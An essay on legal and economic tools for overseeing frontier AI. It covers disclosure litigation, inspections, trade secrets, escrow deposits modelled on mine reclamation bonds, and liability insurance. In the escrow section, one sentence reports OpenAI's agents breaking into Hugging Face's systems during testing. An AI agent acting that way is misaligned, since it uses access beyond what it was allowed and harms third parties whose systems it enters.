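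The company also argued that California's real aim was to remove bias from training data, which would have made the law look more political. Bernal rejected this argument because the language about bias came from a supporter of the bill and did not appear in the statute or in any legislator's statement. Sponsors of future AI bills therefore have good reason to be careful about the purposes they announce.

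*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. Bernal has paused the rest of the case, but developers still have to publish their summaries. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyers where the state's power to demand information ends. AB 2013 makes this hard to answer because its list of 12 topics is open-ended, but a closed list would give a court a clear limit.

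Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warned that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315. The danger to S.B. 53 is real, but New York and Illinois are in other federal circuits, whose courts could disagree with the Ninth Circuit. Chris MacKenzie of ARI told Transformer that xAI would probably lose. The appeals court could also uphold Bernal's refusal without deciding whether AB 2013 is constitutional.

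If intermediate scrutiny becomes the rule, companies could challenge each required disclosure as unnecessary, and some might win delays. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a more relaxed test for laws that require accurate information about commercial products. That test would protect requirements to summarize training data better than requirements to give opinions about risk.

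### Inspection without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment normally requires officials to get consent or a warrant before they enter the private parts of a business. The Supreme Court applied this rule to federal workplace safety inspectors in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), but it let them get a warrant without evidence that a particular company broke the law. They can instead show that they chose the company under a neutral plan, such as a yearly visit to every large employer.

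Courts make an exception for "closely regulated" industries. The leading case is *New York v. Burger* (1987), in which police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court upheld the inspection and set three conditions for others like it:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
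3. The statute does the job of a warrant by telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting when, where and what officials may search.

In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow. A city ordinance let police demand to see hotel guest registers on the spot, and a hotelkeeper who refused could go to jail. The Court struck it down by five votes to four because hotelkeepers had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker first. It said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It declined to add hotels because running one poses no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

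Frontier AI probably does not qualify as a closely regulated industry yet. No federal statute governs it in detail, and California's frontier law has been in force for less than a year, although the danger may be greater than in a junkyard. The Court in *Patel* thought that licensing, taxes and general safety rules were not enough to make hotels closely regulated. A statute that licensed frontier developers and set detailed rules for their laboratories would strengthen the government's case. In 1981 a federal appeals court put drug manufacturing in this category, partly because of the industry's long history of federal regulation.

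The draft SAFE AI Act would place examiners inside companies, and the first time a company locked them out, the question would be whether they needed a warrant. If Congress relied on the exception to the warrant requirement and a court rejected it, the examiners might have no other way to get in. A safer draft would let them enter by consent or under a written schedule, and let them get a warrant quickly if the company refused. Officials could enter without a warrant in a true emergency, such as when staff were destroying evidence of an attack in progress.

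Demands for documents must meet a lower legal standard. An agency can issue a subpoena without a warrant if it has legal authority, the records are relevant and the request is reasonably specific. The company must be able to ask a judge to review the subpoena before being punished for refusing. The statute can require the company to preserve the records during that review. Officials who test Heron through an ordinary customer account probably need neither a subpoena nor a warrant, because the company offers that access to the public.

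### Trade secrets as property

Heron's maker may regard its test questions, safeguards and mix of training data as trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on its pesticides, and the outcome for each batch of data depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted it.

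| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No specific promise of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Limited protection, with disclosure rules set out in advance | No |

Monsanto had relied on a promise in the middle period, but in the last period it knew the terms and chose to submit data in return for permission to sell its products. Where disclosure was a taking, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not use the claim to stop the agency from releasing the data.

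A promise of confidentiality makes companies more willing to hand over sensitive records, but it also binds the regulator. Suppose Congress promised AI developers complete secrecy in 2027 and then decided in 2029 to publish their test results. The government might have to compensate the developers for any trade secrets in the 2027 submissions. A better law would promise confidentiality but list the exceptions from the start, such as warning other developers about a dangerous flaw.

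AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, and companies built many of their datasets before they knew they would have to describe them. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that this could strengthen xAI's claim. But xAI must first identify a secret that the law would expose. Bernal found that xAI had relied on generalities, without alleging that its datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries of their training data.

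The government sometimes loses such cases. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish tobacco companies' ingredient lists. The companies had kept their recipes secret, and the state offered them little in return except letting them keep selling cigarettes. The Supreme Court also narrowed *Monsanto* in 2015, when it described the case as one about dangerous pesticides and refused to apply it to raisins. An AI regulator would therefore do better to ask for information about a model's dangers than for commercial secrets with no bearing on safety.

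The Oregon drug case could change these rules. All three appeals judges rejected the takings claim, and Judge Bea relied on Oregon's long-standing power to disclose trade secrets in the public interest. In their petition, the drug companies ask whether firms in "highly regulated" industries lose any reasonable expectation of keeping their secrets, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day* (2026). If the answer is yes, AI companies would have a further reason to resist being labeled "highly regulated".

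Morgan, whose organisation opposes the Oregon law, compares its effect to corporate espionage. But Oregon had not published any claimed trade secrets by the time of the 2025 ruling, although companies had made more than 10,500 such claims by December 2023. This suggests a different problem, which is that the public may learn very little if companies can mark almost anything as secret. S.B. 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, which Sokhansanj calls a safety valve. A regulator that receives the unredacted version can check whether the redactions are justified.

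European officials work under similar limits. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires them to protect trade secrets and source code, request only data strictly necessary for their task, and delete the data when they no longer need it. EU courts also enforce proportionality, the principle that officials may not demand more than their purpose requires. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's requests to several cement companies because the reasons it gave were too vague. In 2015 the Court had annulled two follow-up inspection orders against Deutsche Bahn because the Commission had told its inspectors about a suspicion that the original order did not cover. The AI Office could lose evidence in the same way if it used an inspection about cyber risk to look for unrelated breaches.

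### Powers that already exist

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, concluded that a full federal licensing system would need new legislation. But the government could obtain information under several older laws.

| Existing power | What officials could obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Reports, records and testimony needed for national defence | Depends on whether Congress has renewed the Act since its 2025 expiry date |
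| FTC Act, section 6(b) | Special reports for a study, even without suspicion of wrongdoing | The FTC deals with consumer protection and competition, and cannot license models |
| Export controls | Information about a model or chip that a company wants to export | Applies only to exports and similar transfers |
| Federal contracts | Test results as a condition of selling to the government | A company can turn down the contract |

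The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, is the most useful of these for safety testing. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to use it to collect information from developers of powerful models about their training, security and safety tests. The department said it had begun doing so by late January 2024. It later proposed a rule for quarterly reports but never completed it, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

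Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials could probably use it to demand the results of tests a company had already run. It is much less clear that they could order new tests, and nothing in the section lets them block the release of a model that fails one. Bullock and colleagues were unconvinced by critics' argument that the Act was about production rather than restriction, but noted that the Commerce Department had mostly used the section to survey particular industries. The department last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

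Section 705 of the Defense Production Act has its own confidentiality rule, which helps protect trade secrets. The maximum fine for a wilful refusal is $10,000, which is small for a large company, although an individual can also go to prison for up to a year. Congress renewed the Act in 2019 for a term ending in September 2025, so the government can use section 705 now only if Congress has since extended it. A regulator that depended on section 705 could lose its main source of information whenever Congress missed a renewal deadline.

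### A demand for biological-weapons test results

Suppose a new AI regulator wants the full results of Heron's biological-weapons tests. A bad statute might read:

> The developer shall publish all information relating to biological-weapons risk, including full test results, and explain why the model is safe for society. Inspectors may enter the developer's premises at any time to check that the publication is complete. The developer shall pay $1 million for each day it fails to comply.

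The duty to explain why Heron is "safe for society" would require the company to give an opinion on a public controversy, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. Publishing the full results could expose trade secrets and, worse, Heron's most dangerous answers. "All information relating to" risk has no clear limit and could cover every email on the subject. The power to enter "at any time" puts no limits on the inspectors' discretion, so it would probably fail in court even if AI were a closely regulated industry. The daily penalty also starts before the company has a chance to seek a judge's review.

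With a better statute behind it, the regulator could send this demand instead:

> Within 21 days, send the regulator the records of every test you ran between 1 January and 31 March on whether Heron helps users make biological weapons, including tests you stopped early. For each test, give the model version, questions, answers, scoring method and number of attempts. Include any assessment of the results you have already written, but you need not write a new one. Mark any trade secrets. The regulator will keep the records confidential, except where section 12 of the Act allows it to warn other developers or public health authorities of a serious danger. You have 14 days to ask a federal court to narrow or cancel this demand. If you do, no penalty will run until the court decides. You must preserve the records in the meantime.

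The second version asks for existing records on one subject over a fixed period. It can include the company's opinions only if they are already in writing, so nobody has to take a new position on Heron's risks. The company knows the confidentiality terms before it submits anything, which weakens a later takings claim. It can also go to court before it faces a fine, and it may have a right to a jury if the regulator seeks a fine.

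Inspectors who doubted the records were complete could apply for a warrant. If Congress also wanted the public to know the results, a separate clause could require the company to publish the name, date and score of each test, but not the questions or answers. A judge could strike down that clause and leave the confidential demand in place if the statute made the two severable.

Heron might remain on sale while the company contested the demand in court. The statute could require the court to hear such cases within days. It could also let the judge order the company to hand over the undisputed records at once. Heron's maker might then have to send the scores immediately, while the judge decided whether officials could also see its method for filtering dangerous questions.

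## Escrow deposits paid before high-risk deployment

If criminals used Heron to shut down a hospital network, the victims could sue its maker, and the prospect of paying damages gives the maker a reason to take care. That incentive weakens once the possible harm exceeds the company's assets, because a bankrupt company pays only part of its debts and its shareholders lose only what they invested. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, as an American Economic Association article on Texas oil drillers explains.

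An escrow deposit would set money aside for victims before the product goes on sale, and the company would get it back after some years without harm. (Custodial escrow is something else: a third party holds a copy of a model's code or weights.)

As of December 2026, escrow deposits are only a proposal. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does not require a deposit, and the published summaries of its revised version, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the Ban Superintelligence Act do not mention one.

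The mathematician Thorsten Schmidt and the law professor Silja Vöneky worked out the idea in detail in *Neue Wege zur adaptiven Regulierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Technologien* (2021). They modelled the deposit on the capital that banks must hold against losses.

### How the scheme would work

The deposit would supplement approval rules and lawsuits, both of which have failed in other industries. Regulators certified Boeing's 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed. Purdue Pharma, which sold the opioid OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy when thousands of plaintiffs sued it. Schmidt and Vöneky's scheme has seven parts:

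1. Classification: a law lists the kinds of AI product and service that look high-risk, and a commission of independent experts decides whether a particular one belongs on the list.
2. Scenarios: the experts describe what could go wrong, how much each failure would cost and how likely it is. If the product is too new to have a record, they propose test cases to produce some data.
3. Deposit: the experts set a sum that reflects both the product's risk and the company's finances.
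4. Fund: the company pays the sum into a fund, which keeps a separate account for each company and pays for damage the product causes. If there is none, the company gets its money back after perhaps five to ten years.
5. Monitoring: the company collects data on how the product performs in use.
6. Testing: the company must have a valid way of testing the product's safety before it can start selling.
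7. Reassessment: the experts look at the product again, possibly every year, and raise or lower the deposit.

The company pays the deposit after it finishes developing the product and before it starts selling it. Research is exempt, which protects laboratories that may never have anything to sell. But the fund would then hold no money for damage a model does while its maker is still testing it, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

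Schmidt and Vöneky see the deposit as a way to let new products onto the market sooner. A country with an ageing population and poor public transport might want driverless cars before anyone can prove them safe. It could relax its approval rules and rely on the fund to compensate people the cars injure. This is reasonable if money can make up for the harm and the fund holds enough of it, though the second condition is harder to meet.

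### Why bankruptcy favours the riskier product

The case for a deposit rests on arithmetic. Suppose a company worth $100 million can launch either of two products, each with a 99% chance of going well and a 1% chance of going badly wrong. Product B earns slightly more than product A if it goes well, but does far more damage if it goes wrong.

| $ million | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Company's final worth if all goes well (99%) | 110 | 112 |
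| Company's final worth if it goes wrong (1%) | −50 | −900 |
| Average, counting the whole loss | 108.4 | 101.88 |
| Average for the owners, who cannot end below zero | 108.9 | 110.88 |
| Average loss that nobody at the company pays | 0.5 | 9 |
| Owners' average after a charge equal to that loss | 108.4 | 101.88 |

Society as a whole does better with A, but the owners prefer B. Bankruptcy wipes out their $100 million whether the company ends up $50 million or $900 million in debt, so only the good outcomes differ for them. A 99% chance of $112 million under B is worth $110.88 million to them, which is more than a 99% chance of $110 million under A. That figure would be the same if B's worst case were a debt of $900 billion.

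If the state charges the company in advance for the average loss that would fall on other people, the company pays 1% of $50 million for A or 1% of $900 million for B. The average outcome for the owners then matches society's under each option, so they choose A.

The example leaves out some things that restrain real companies. Managers may fear prison or disgrace, and a company that expects large future profits has more to lose than its present assets. A firm worth $1 trillion also has a strong reason to avoid a $1 billion accident, since it would have to pay in full. The distortion is worst for small companies with dangerous products, and for any company if the harm is large enough.

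The most extreme case is AI more capable than people in every field. Schmidt and Vöneky argue that a company would pursue the enormous profits from such a system and ignore the risk of losing control of it. This is why such systems need regulation, but no deposit could cover the harm from losing control of one.

### How large the deposit should be

To set the deposit, Schmidt and Vöneky adapt a formula from research on taxing banks for the risks they create. Reconstructed with the definition of shortfall used in that research, it reads:

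> ρ = (g ÷ c) × P(w < 0) × ES, where ES = −E[w | w < 0]

Here ρ is the deposit and w is what the company is worth at the end, so P(w < 0) is the chance that it goes bankrupt with debts it cannot pay. ES, the expected shortfall, is the average size of those unpaid debts when it goes bankrupt. Each dollar of unpaid debt costs the public g, and each dollar of capital costs the company c.

For product B, the chance is 0.01 and the shortfall is $900 million, so the deposit is $9 million if g and c both equal 1. If the public bears $1.20 in costs for every dollar the company leaves unpaid (g = 1.2), the deposit rises to $10.8 million. If instead capital is scarce and every dollar set aside costs the company $1.50 (c = 1.5), the deposit falls to $6 million, because a smaller deposit then costs the company just as much. The formula sets the company's cost of making the deposit, c × ρ, equal to the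 average cost it leaves to everyone else.

ES should be averaged only over outcomes that end in bankruptcy. An average over all outcomes already includes the 1% chance of bankruptcy, so using it in the formula would count that chance twice and set B's deposit at $90,000.

The variable w represents the company's finances. Suppose Heron has a one in a thousand chance of enabling a cyberattack costing $5 billion. A maker worth $2 billion would leave $3 billion unpaid, so its deposit would be $3 million. A maker worth $10 billion could pay for the whole attack and would owe no deposit. This is logical if the only aim is to correct for bankruptcy, but the largest AI companies would often pay no deposit, and their victims would still have to win a lawsuit before receiving any money.

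The banking research adds a second charge for losses that hit many firms at once. Schmidt and Vöneky leave this charge out for simplicity, but it could matter a good deal for AI. If hundreds of companies built their products on Heron, one flaw could bankrupt many of them in the same week.

The experts will rarely agree on the probabilities. Schmidt and Vöneky would combine two estimates by giving more weight to the expert with the steadier record. In symbols, again reconstructed:

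> ρ = θρ₁ + (1 − θ)ρ₂, with θ = v₂ ÷ (v₁ + v₂)

The two experts propose deposits of ρ₁ and ρ₂, and v₁ and v₂ measure how much each expert's past estimates have varied. Suppose the first expert proposes $6 million and has a variance of 1, while the second proposes $16 million and has a variance of 4. The weight θ on the first expert's figure is 4 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.8, so the deposit is 0.8 × $6 million + 0.2 × $16 million, or $8 million. A simple average would give $11 million. The commission could instead adopt the highest or lowest figure, but a single expert could then manipulate the result.

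This method comes from insurance, where forecasters find out every year how wrong they were, but an expert on AI catastrophes has no such record. The formula also gives a high weight to consistent experts, even if they always underestimate a danger by the same amount. If both experts rely on the same flawed biology test, averaging their answers doesn't remove the flaw.

If one expert puts B's chance of disaster at 0.1% and another at 5%, the deposit could be anywhere from $900,000 to $45 million. Schmidt and Vöneky accept that ordinary probabilities may fail under deep uncertainty. They point to mathematical methods that work with a range of probabilities, but don't apply them to a deposit.

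### What the deposit would pay for, and whom it would deter

The scheme is meant to compensate victims and discourage dangerous products, but a deposit set by the formula compensates victims badly. If product B fails, the company will be unable to pay $900 million of its victims' losses, and the $9 million in escrow will cover only 1% of that shortfall.

The formula produces a small deposit because it multiplies the loss by its probability, as an insurer does when it sets a premium. An insurer can pay out $900 million on a $9 million premium only if many other customers pay premiums too. Schmidt and Vöneky would keep each company's deposit in its own account, so other companies' deposits could not help cover the loss.

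The refund weakens the second promise. In the banking research, the payment is a tax that the bank never gets back. A deposit that the company expects to recover costs it much less. Suppose B's owners deposit $9 million of their own money and have a 1% chance of losing it, which costs them $90,000 on average. B is then worth $110.79 million to them and A about $108.9 million, so they still choose B. If the $9 million comes out of the company's existing $100 million, the risk of losing it doesn't deter them, because they would lose that money in a bankruptcy anyway.

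The threat of forfeiture would change the owners' minds only if B's deposit exceeded A's by more than $198 million. If each deposit covered the entire unpaid loss, $900 million for B and $50 million for A, the owners would face the same averages as under the tax, and the victims would get their money. A refundable deposit can therefore both change the owners' minds and compensate victims, but only at about a hundred times the size that the formula gives. A company worth $100 million would then have to deposit nine times its own value before it could sell anything.

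Few laws require that much even of nuclear operators. German reactor operators are in principle liable without limit, but Schmidt and Vöneky note that the law effectively caps their liability at €2.5 billion and the state pays for damage beyond that.

### The price of waiting

A refundable deposit also costs the company whatever it could have earned with the money. At a compound return of 8% a year, a company that deposits $1 billion for seven years forgoes about $714 million. The cost falls if the fund pays interest.

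| Years held | Earnings forgone on $1 billion at 8% | The same if the fund pays 4% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $469 million | $253 million |
| 7 | $714 million | $398 million |
| 10 | $1,159 million | $679 million |

At a discount rate of 8% a year, a promise of $1 billion in seven years is worth about $583 million today. Investors also expect a return for locking up their money. Catastrophe bonds are expensive partly because their buyers put up the full amount in advance, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026).

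The delay in returning the deposit provides some of the deterrence that the threat of forfeiture fails to provide. In this example, the interest lost during the delay deters B's owners far more than the chance of losing the deposit. If they must leave $9 million in the fund for seven years without interest, the wait costs them about $3.7 million in today's money. That lowers B's value to them to about $107.1 million, so they choose A, which needs a deposit of only $500,000 and is worth about $108.7 million.

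Legislators would have to decide what purpose the interest on deposits should serve. If the fund paid the full market return, it would be fair to careful companies but would barely discourage careless ones. Paying no interest would in effect tax every risky product, including those that never hurt anyone, though the tax would at least rise with the experts' estimate of the risk.

Whether a company can afford the deposit depends on its size. A developer that just reaches the top tier of the FRONTIER Act spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so a $1 billion deposit would equal nearly four months' spending. For a developer at the bottom of the middle tier, it would equal three years' spending.

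Models also go out of date much faster than developers would get their deposits back. If a developer released three models a year and paid $1 billion for each, it would have $21 billion locked up by the end of the seventh year, most of it for models that few people still used. One deposit for the whole company, which the experts adjust every year, would avoid this. It would also fit Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies instead of models.

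The rules may well change within seven years. Paech's *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act had barely taken effect when the Commission proposed changing it. A company that paid in 2027 would want its refund terms set in a statute or contract that a later government could not easily rewrite.

### When the company gets its money back

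Schmidt and Vöneky propose repaying the deposit only if the product has caused no losses or damage. That condition is too strict for a general-purpose model. With 50 million users over seven years, Heron is bound to harm someone, and it would make little sense to hold back $1 billion over a proven claim of $10,000. A workable law would deduct valid claims and return the rest.

It would also have to specify which harms cost the maker its deposit. If a criminal uses Heron to defraud pensioners, the criminal is mainly to blame, but Heron's safeguards may have been poor. Schmidt and Vöneky recognise misuse by outsiders as a risk of AI products but don't specify when the maker should lose its deposit over it.

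Another difficulty is that the company collects the monitoring data that determines whether it gets a refund. With $1 billion at stake, it has good reason not to look hard for problems. Schmidt and Vöneky expect honest data to help companies by proving that a product is safe enough for a smaller deposit, but this applies only to safe products. For other products, an independent party would have to collect or at least check the data, and people who were harmed would need a way to claim on the fund directly.

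Some harm also appears late. A stolen copy of Heron's weights might stay hidden for years before anyone used it. If the developer had published the weights, copies would keep running after the refund.

### Mine reclamation bonds

The US has had a similar scheme for coal mining since 1977. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act requires companies to restore the land they dig up. Before mining, a company must give the regulator a bond large enough to pay for the restoration if the company fails to do it.

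The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has examined how well this works. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) found that state and federal regulators held about $10.2 billion in 2017, in three forms:

- Surety bonds ($7.8 billion), in which another company promises to pay or do the work.
- Collateral ($1.2 billion), such as cash, letters of credit or government bonds.
- Self-bonds ($1.2 billion), in which the mining company merely promises to pay.

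Between July 2007 and June 2016, mine operators forfeited more than 450 of these guarantees. The money covered the restoration in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%. In the other 26%, officials did not yet know whether it would be enough. Among the cases with a known result, the money fell short in roughly three in ten. These figures exclude the states' bond pools, in which operators post less than the full cost and pay into a common fund.

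Officials said the shortfalls arose mainly because some operators had departed from the mining plan on which the regulator based its estimate, and because some mines had polluted water in ways nobody had foreseen. Both problems have parallels in AI, where a company may retrain a model after the assessment or users may find an ability that the tests missed.

Mines are in most respects an easier case than AI. An engineer can estimate the cost of moving a given amount of earth, and the damage mostly stays near the site. Mining regulators also ask for the full estimated cost of restoration, yet three in ten bonds still fell short. Suppose restoring a mine would cost $10 million and the operator has a 5% chance of going bankrupt. A mining regulator would ask for a $10 million bond, while Schmidt and Vöneky's formula would set the deposit at $500,000 at most.

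Reassessment helps only while the company can still pay. GAO describes an operator on Navajo land that provided an extra $5.7 million when officials found they had asked for too little. In Wyoming, officials cut one mine's bond by almost $35 million, mainly because fuel had become cheaper. But when Utah recalculated a bond in 2014 and asked for about $195,000 on top of the existing $445,000, the operator had already filed for bankruptcy and never paid. Officials later expected the original $445,000 to be enough.

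Regulators may also hesitate to ask for a larger deposit. Savage (2022), of the environmental group Appalachian Voices, told a House committee that agencies avoid using all their enforcement powers because they fear pushing coal companies into insolvency. A year earlier, the group had estimated that restoring mines closed or idled since 1977 in seven Appalachian states would cost $7.5 billion to $9.8 billion, while bonds totaled $3.8 billion. An AI regulator could face the same dilemma after a bad incident, when the experts would want a larger deposit but investors would be leaving.

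The form of the guarantee matters as much as its size. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Vows Changes to Mine Cleanup Program* (2016) reports that three of the four largest US coal companies filed for bankruptcy within about a year, with more than $2 billion outstanding in self-bonds, which are companies' own promises to pay for mine cleanup. "There is no money behind that promise," said Joe Pizarchik, the head of the federal mining regulator. GAO recommended that Congress abolish self-bonds but reported that it had not done so by February 2026.

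Surety bonds are safer, though the surety can fail too. GAO's *The Availability of Reclamation Bonds for Surface Coal Mining* (1989) reports that six surety companies became insolvent between 1985 and 1987, and that mine operators had to replace about 1,300 bonds worth some $50 million. Cash in a protected account avoids both problems, which is an advantage of Schmidt and Vöneky's fund. The law would have to keep the account out of the company's bankruptcy estate, or banks and landlords would claim the money alongside the victims.

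Mining shows that refunds can work. Regulators have released the bonds on more than three million acres of coal land since 1978, according to the National Mining Association's *Mine Reclamation 2025* (2025). Operators must show that plants have grown successfully for five years, or for ten in dry areas. In West Virginia, land that is to become forest needs at least 500 woody plants per acre, from at least five species of tree, which an inspector can count. Nobody has yet written a comparable test for whether an AI model has done no harm.

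Harm that may continue indefinitely needs a different arrangement. Pennsylvania uses trust funds for mines whose polluted water may need treatment indefinitely. The Pennsylvania DEP's *Bureau of Mining Programs April 23, 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the state's fully funded trusts held $367.3 million against a target of $274.6 million. Seven others held $57.1 million against a target of $125 million. The surplus in the full trusts is larger than the shortfall in the others, but each trust serves particular sites. If AI companies had separate accounts, some victims could similarly go unpaid even when the accounts held enough money in total.

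A January 2026 mining bill from Representative Chris Deluzio contains two improvements that an AI law could borrow. It would require regulators to presume early closure when they set a mine's bond, and would make the mine's major owners jointly liable with the permit holder (congress.wiki's *Bond Improvement and Reclamation Assurance Act of 2026* (2026)). Without a rule on owners, a rich AI company could launch its riskiest model through a subsidiary with almost no assets. The bill has not progressed since its introduction.

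### Start-ups, overregulation and experts

The most obvious objection to a deposit is that new companies cannot afford it. Schmidt and Vöneky reply that the large technology companies clearly can, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also expects major developers to be able to afford high premiums for catastrophe insurance. Start-ups, in Schmidt and Vöneky's view, can raise the deposit from investors, who would know that the money comes back and who often wait years for a profit. Tesla, for example, did not make an annual profit until 2020. Funding a deposit would also make investors examine dangers that the founders play down. If a product is valuable but too risky for private investors, the state could help, as Germany did when it bought a stake in the vaccine maker CureVac.

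One advantage of escrow deposits is that investors can demand changes before a launch. But a start-up that raises $100 million and deposits $50 million has only half its money left to spend on engineers. If the state pays the deposit instead, taxpayers bear the risk that the scheme was meant to spare them.

Experience in other industries suggests that escrow deposits would hurt small companies. A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond what they could pay for themselves. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms then caused much less environmental harm and produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Coal operators, particularly small ones, had more trouble getting surety bonds after 1984, as GAO (1989) told Congress.

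The Texas result is the best evidence that companies behave differently when they must answer for damage they could not otherwise pay for. Oil production also moved to firms that polluted less. An escrow requirement for AI would move business to the few companies that already dominate the field, but nobody has shown that their models are safer than a start-up's.

Schmidt and Vöneky would let legislators define "high-risk" after consulting companies and researchers, judge products by the damage they could do, and include only the most evident cases. These limits address the possible objection that the term is too vague and will spread to harmless products. They also reject the argument that it is too early to regulate, because it will seem too early until it is too late. The definition is manageable for a driverless car but harder to apply to Heron, which writes emails for one customer and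 designs experiments for another. The experts would have to assess uses that Heron's maker never planned.

Schmidt and Vöneky are optimistic about the supply of independent experts. German law already relies on ethics committees for drug trials and on an expert commission for genetically modified organisms. Schmidt and Vöneky would have the members of an AI commission disclose their ties to companies and come from different fields, and an act of parliament would set out how the state appoints them. These safeguards help against bias, but they don't make up for a lack of knowledge. Drug committees can draw on decades of similar trials, whereas an AI commission would have to put a price on events that have never happened, and every company would have a financial reason to argue for a lower one.

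### Separate accounts or a common fund

A final objection is that careful companies should not pay for careless ones, so Schmidt and Vöneky give each company its own account. If company X's product does harm, the victims draw first on X's deposit and then on X's other assets, but not on company Y's money.

If the whole fund were liable instead, they say, the state would have to guarantee Y's refund, which would be expensive. Suppose 100 companies each sell something like product B and deposit $9 million. The fund holds $900 million, and on average one of the 100 fails and leaves $900 million in damages unpaid. The fund can compensate the victims in full, but the other 99 companies are still owed $891 million, so taxpayers cover 99% of the loss.

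Without refunds, the common fund would break even on average, but there would be about a 26% chance that two or more companies failed and the money ran out. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) proposes a fund closer to this, in which AI companies pay in advance according to their risk, with separate arrangements for each sector. An essay in *Lawfare* goes further, proposing that all frontier developers share the cost of damage that one of them cannot pay for. Under either plan, Y would lose money through no fault of its own, but it would also have a reason to care how X tests its models.

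## Insurance, risk bonds and shared liability as alternatives to deposits

A deposit big enough to compensate the victims of an AI catastrophe could exceed everything the developer owns. The money could instead come from an insurer that charges a yearly premium, from investors who buy a bond, or from rival developers, who would cover what a bankrupt company still owed. As of December 2026, no US law requires frontier developers to arrange any of these.

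### Why insurers avoid AI catastrophes

Insurance works best when losses are frequent, similar and unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use AI, each with an independent 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It can expect about ten claims a year, costing $10 million. The chance of more than 20 is below 0.2%, so the insurer can charge each business $12,000 a year and keep a modest reserve.

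Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use Heron, and a single flaw in it would cause all the losses. Claims still average $10 million a year, but 99 years in 100 have no claims, and in the other year all 1,000 businesses claim. Those claims would total $1 billion, or 83 years of premiums.

The AI market is closer to the second case. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurers and AI researchers, says that three companies provide the models used in more than 80% of deployments. It also warns that past claims are a poor guide to future ones, because the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months.

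In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard tests of insurability and found that it failed three. The largest possible loss is too high, the average loss is too large and uncertain, and customers know far more than insurers do about how they use AI. The association also found hints that the businesses keenest to buy cover are the heaviest users and those that have already had serious incidents. An insurer that charged everyone the same would therefore attract the riskiest customers.

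### The AI insurance market in 2026

Many businesses have some cover for AI by accident, because their older policies don't mention it. Insurers are now removing it. More than 60 US insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from business policies, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). (Fathom sponsored the paper, which recommends licensing IVOs.)

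Most of the filings use standard clauses. One of these clauses removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a broader clause that excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business could lose its cover merely because someone suing it mentioned AI. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the exclusions were still spreading in November and that most businesses had not checked their policies.

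Specialist insurers sell explicit AI cover, but only up to $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly found cover of up to $300 million, which is still small compared with the claims against it. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to insure themselves, according to EconoFact. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

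The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries are exaggerated. They argued in May 2026 that existing policies pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. This is plausible for everyday errors, such as a chatbot that misquotes a refund policy. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of making their customers more secure.

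### Making insurance compulsory

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. An insurer with $1 billion at stake would have good reason to inspect Heron's safeguards and charge more if they were weak. But insurance gives Heron's maker less reason to be careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes. A large deductible would restore some of its incentive to prevent them.

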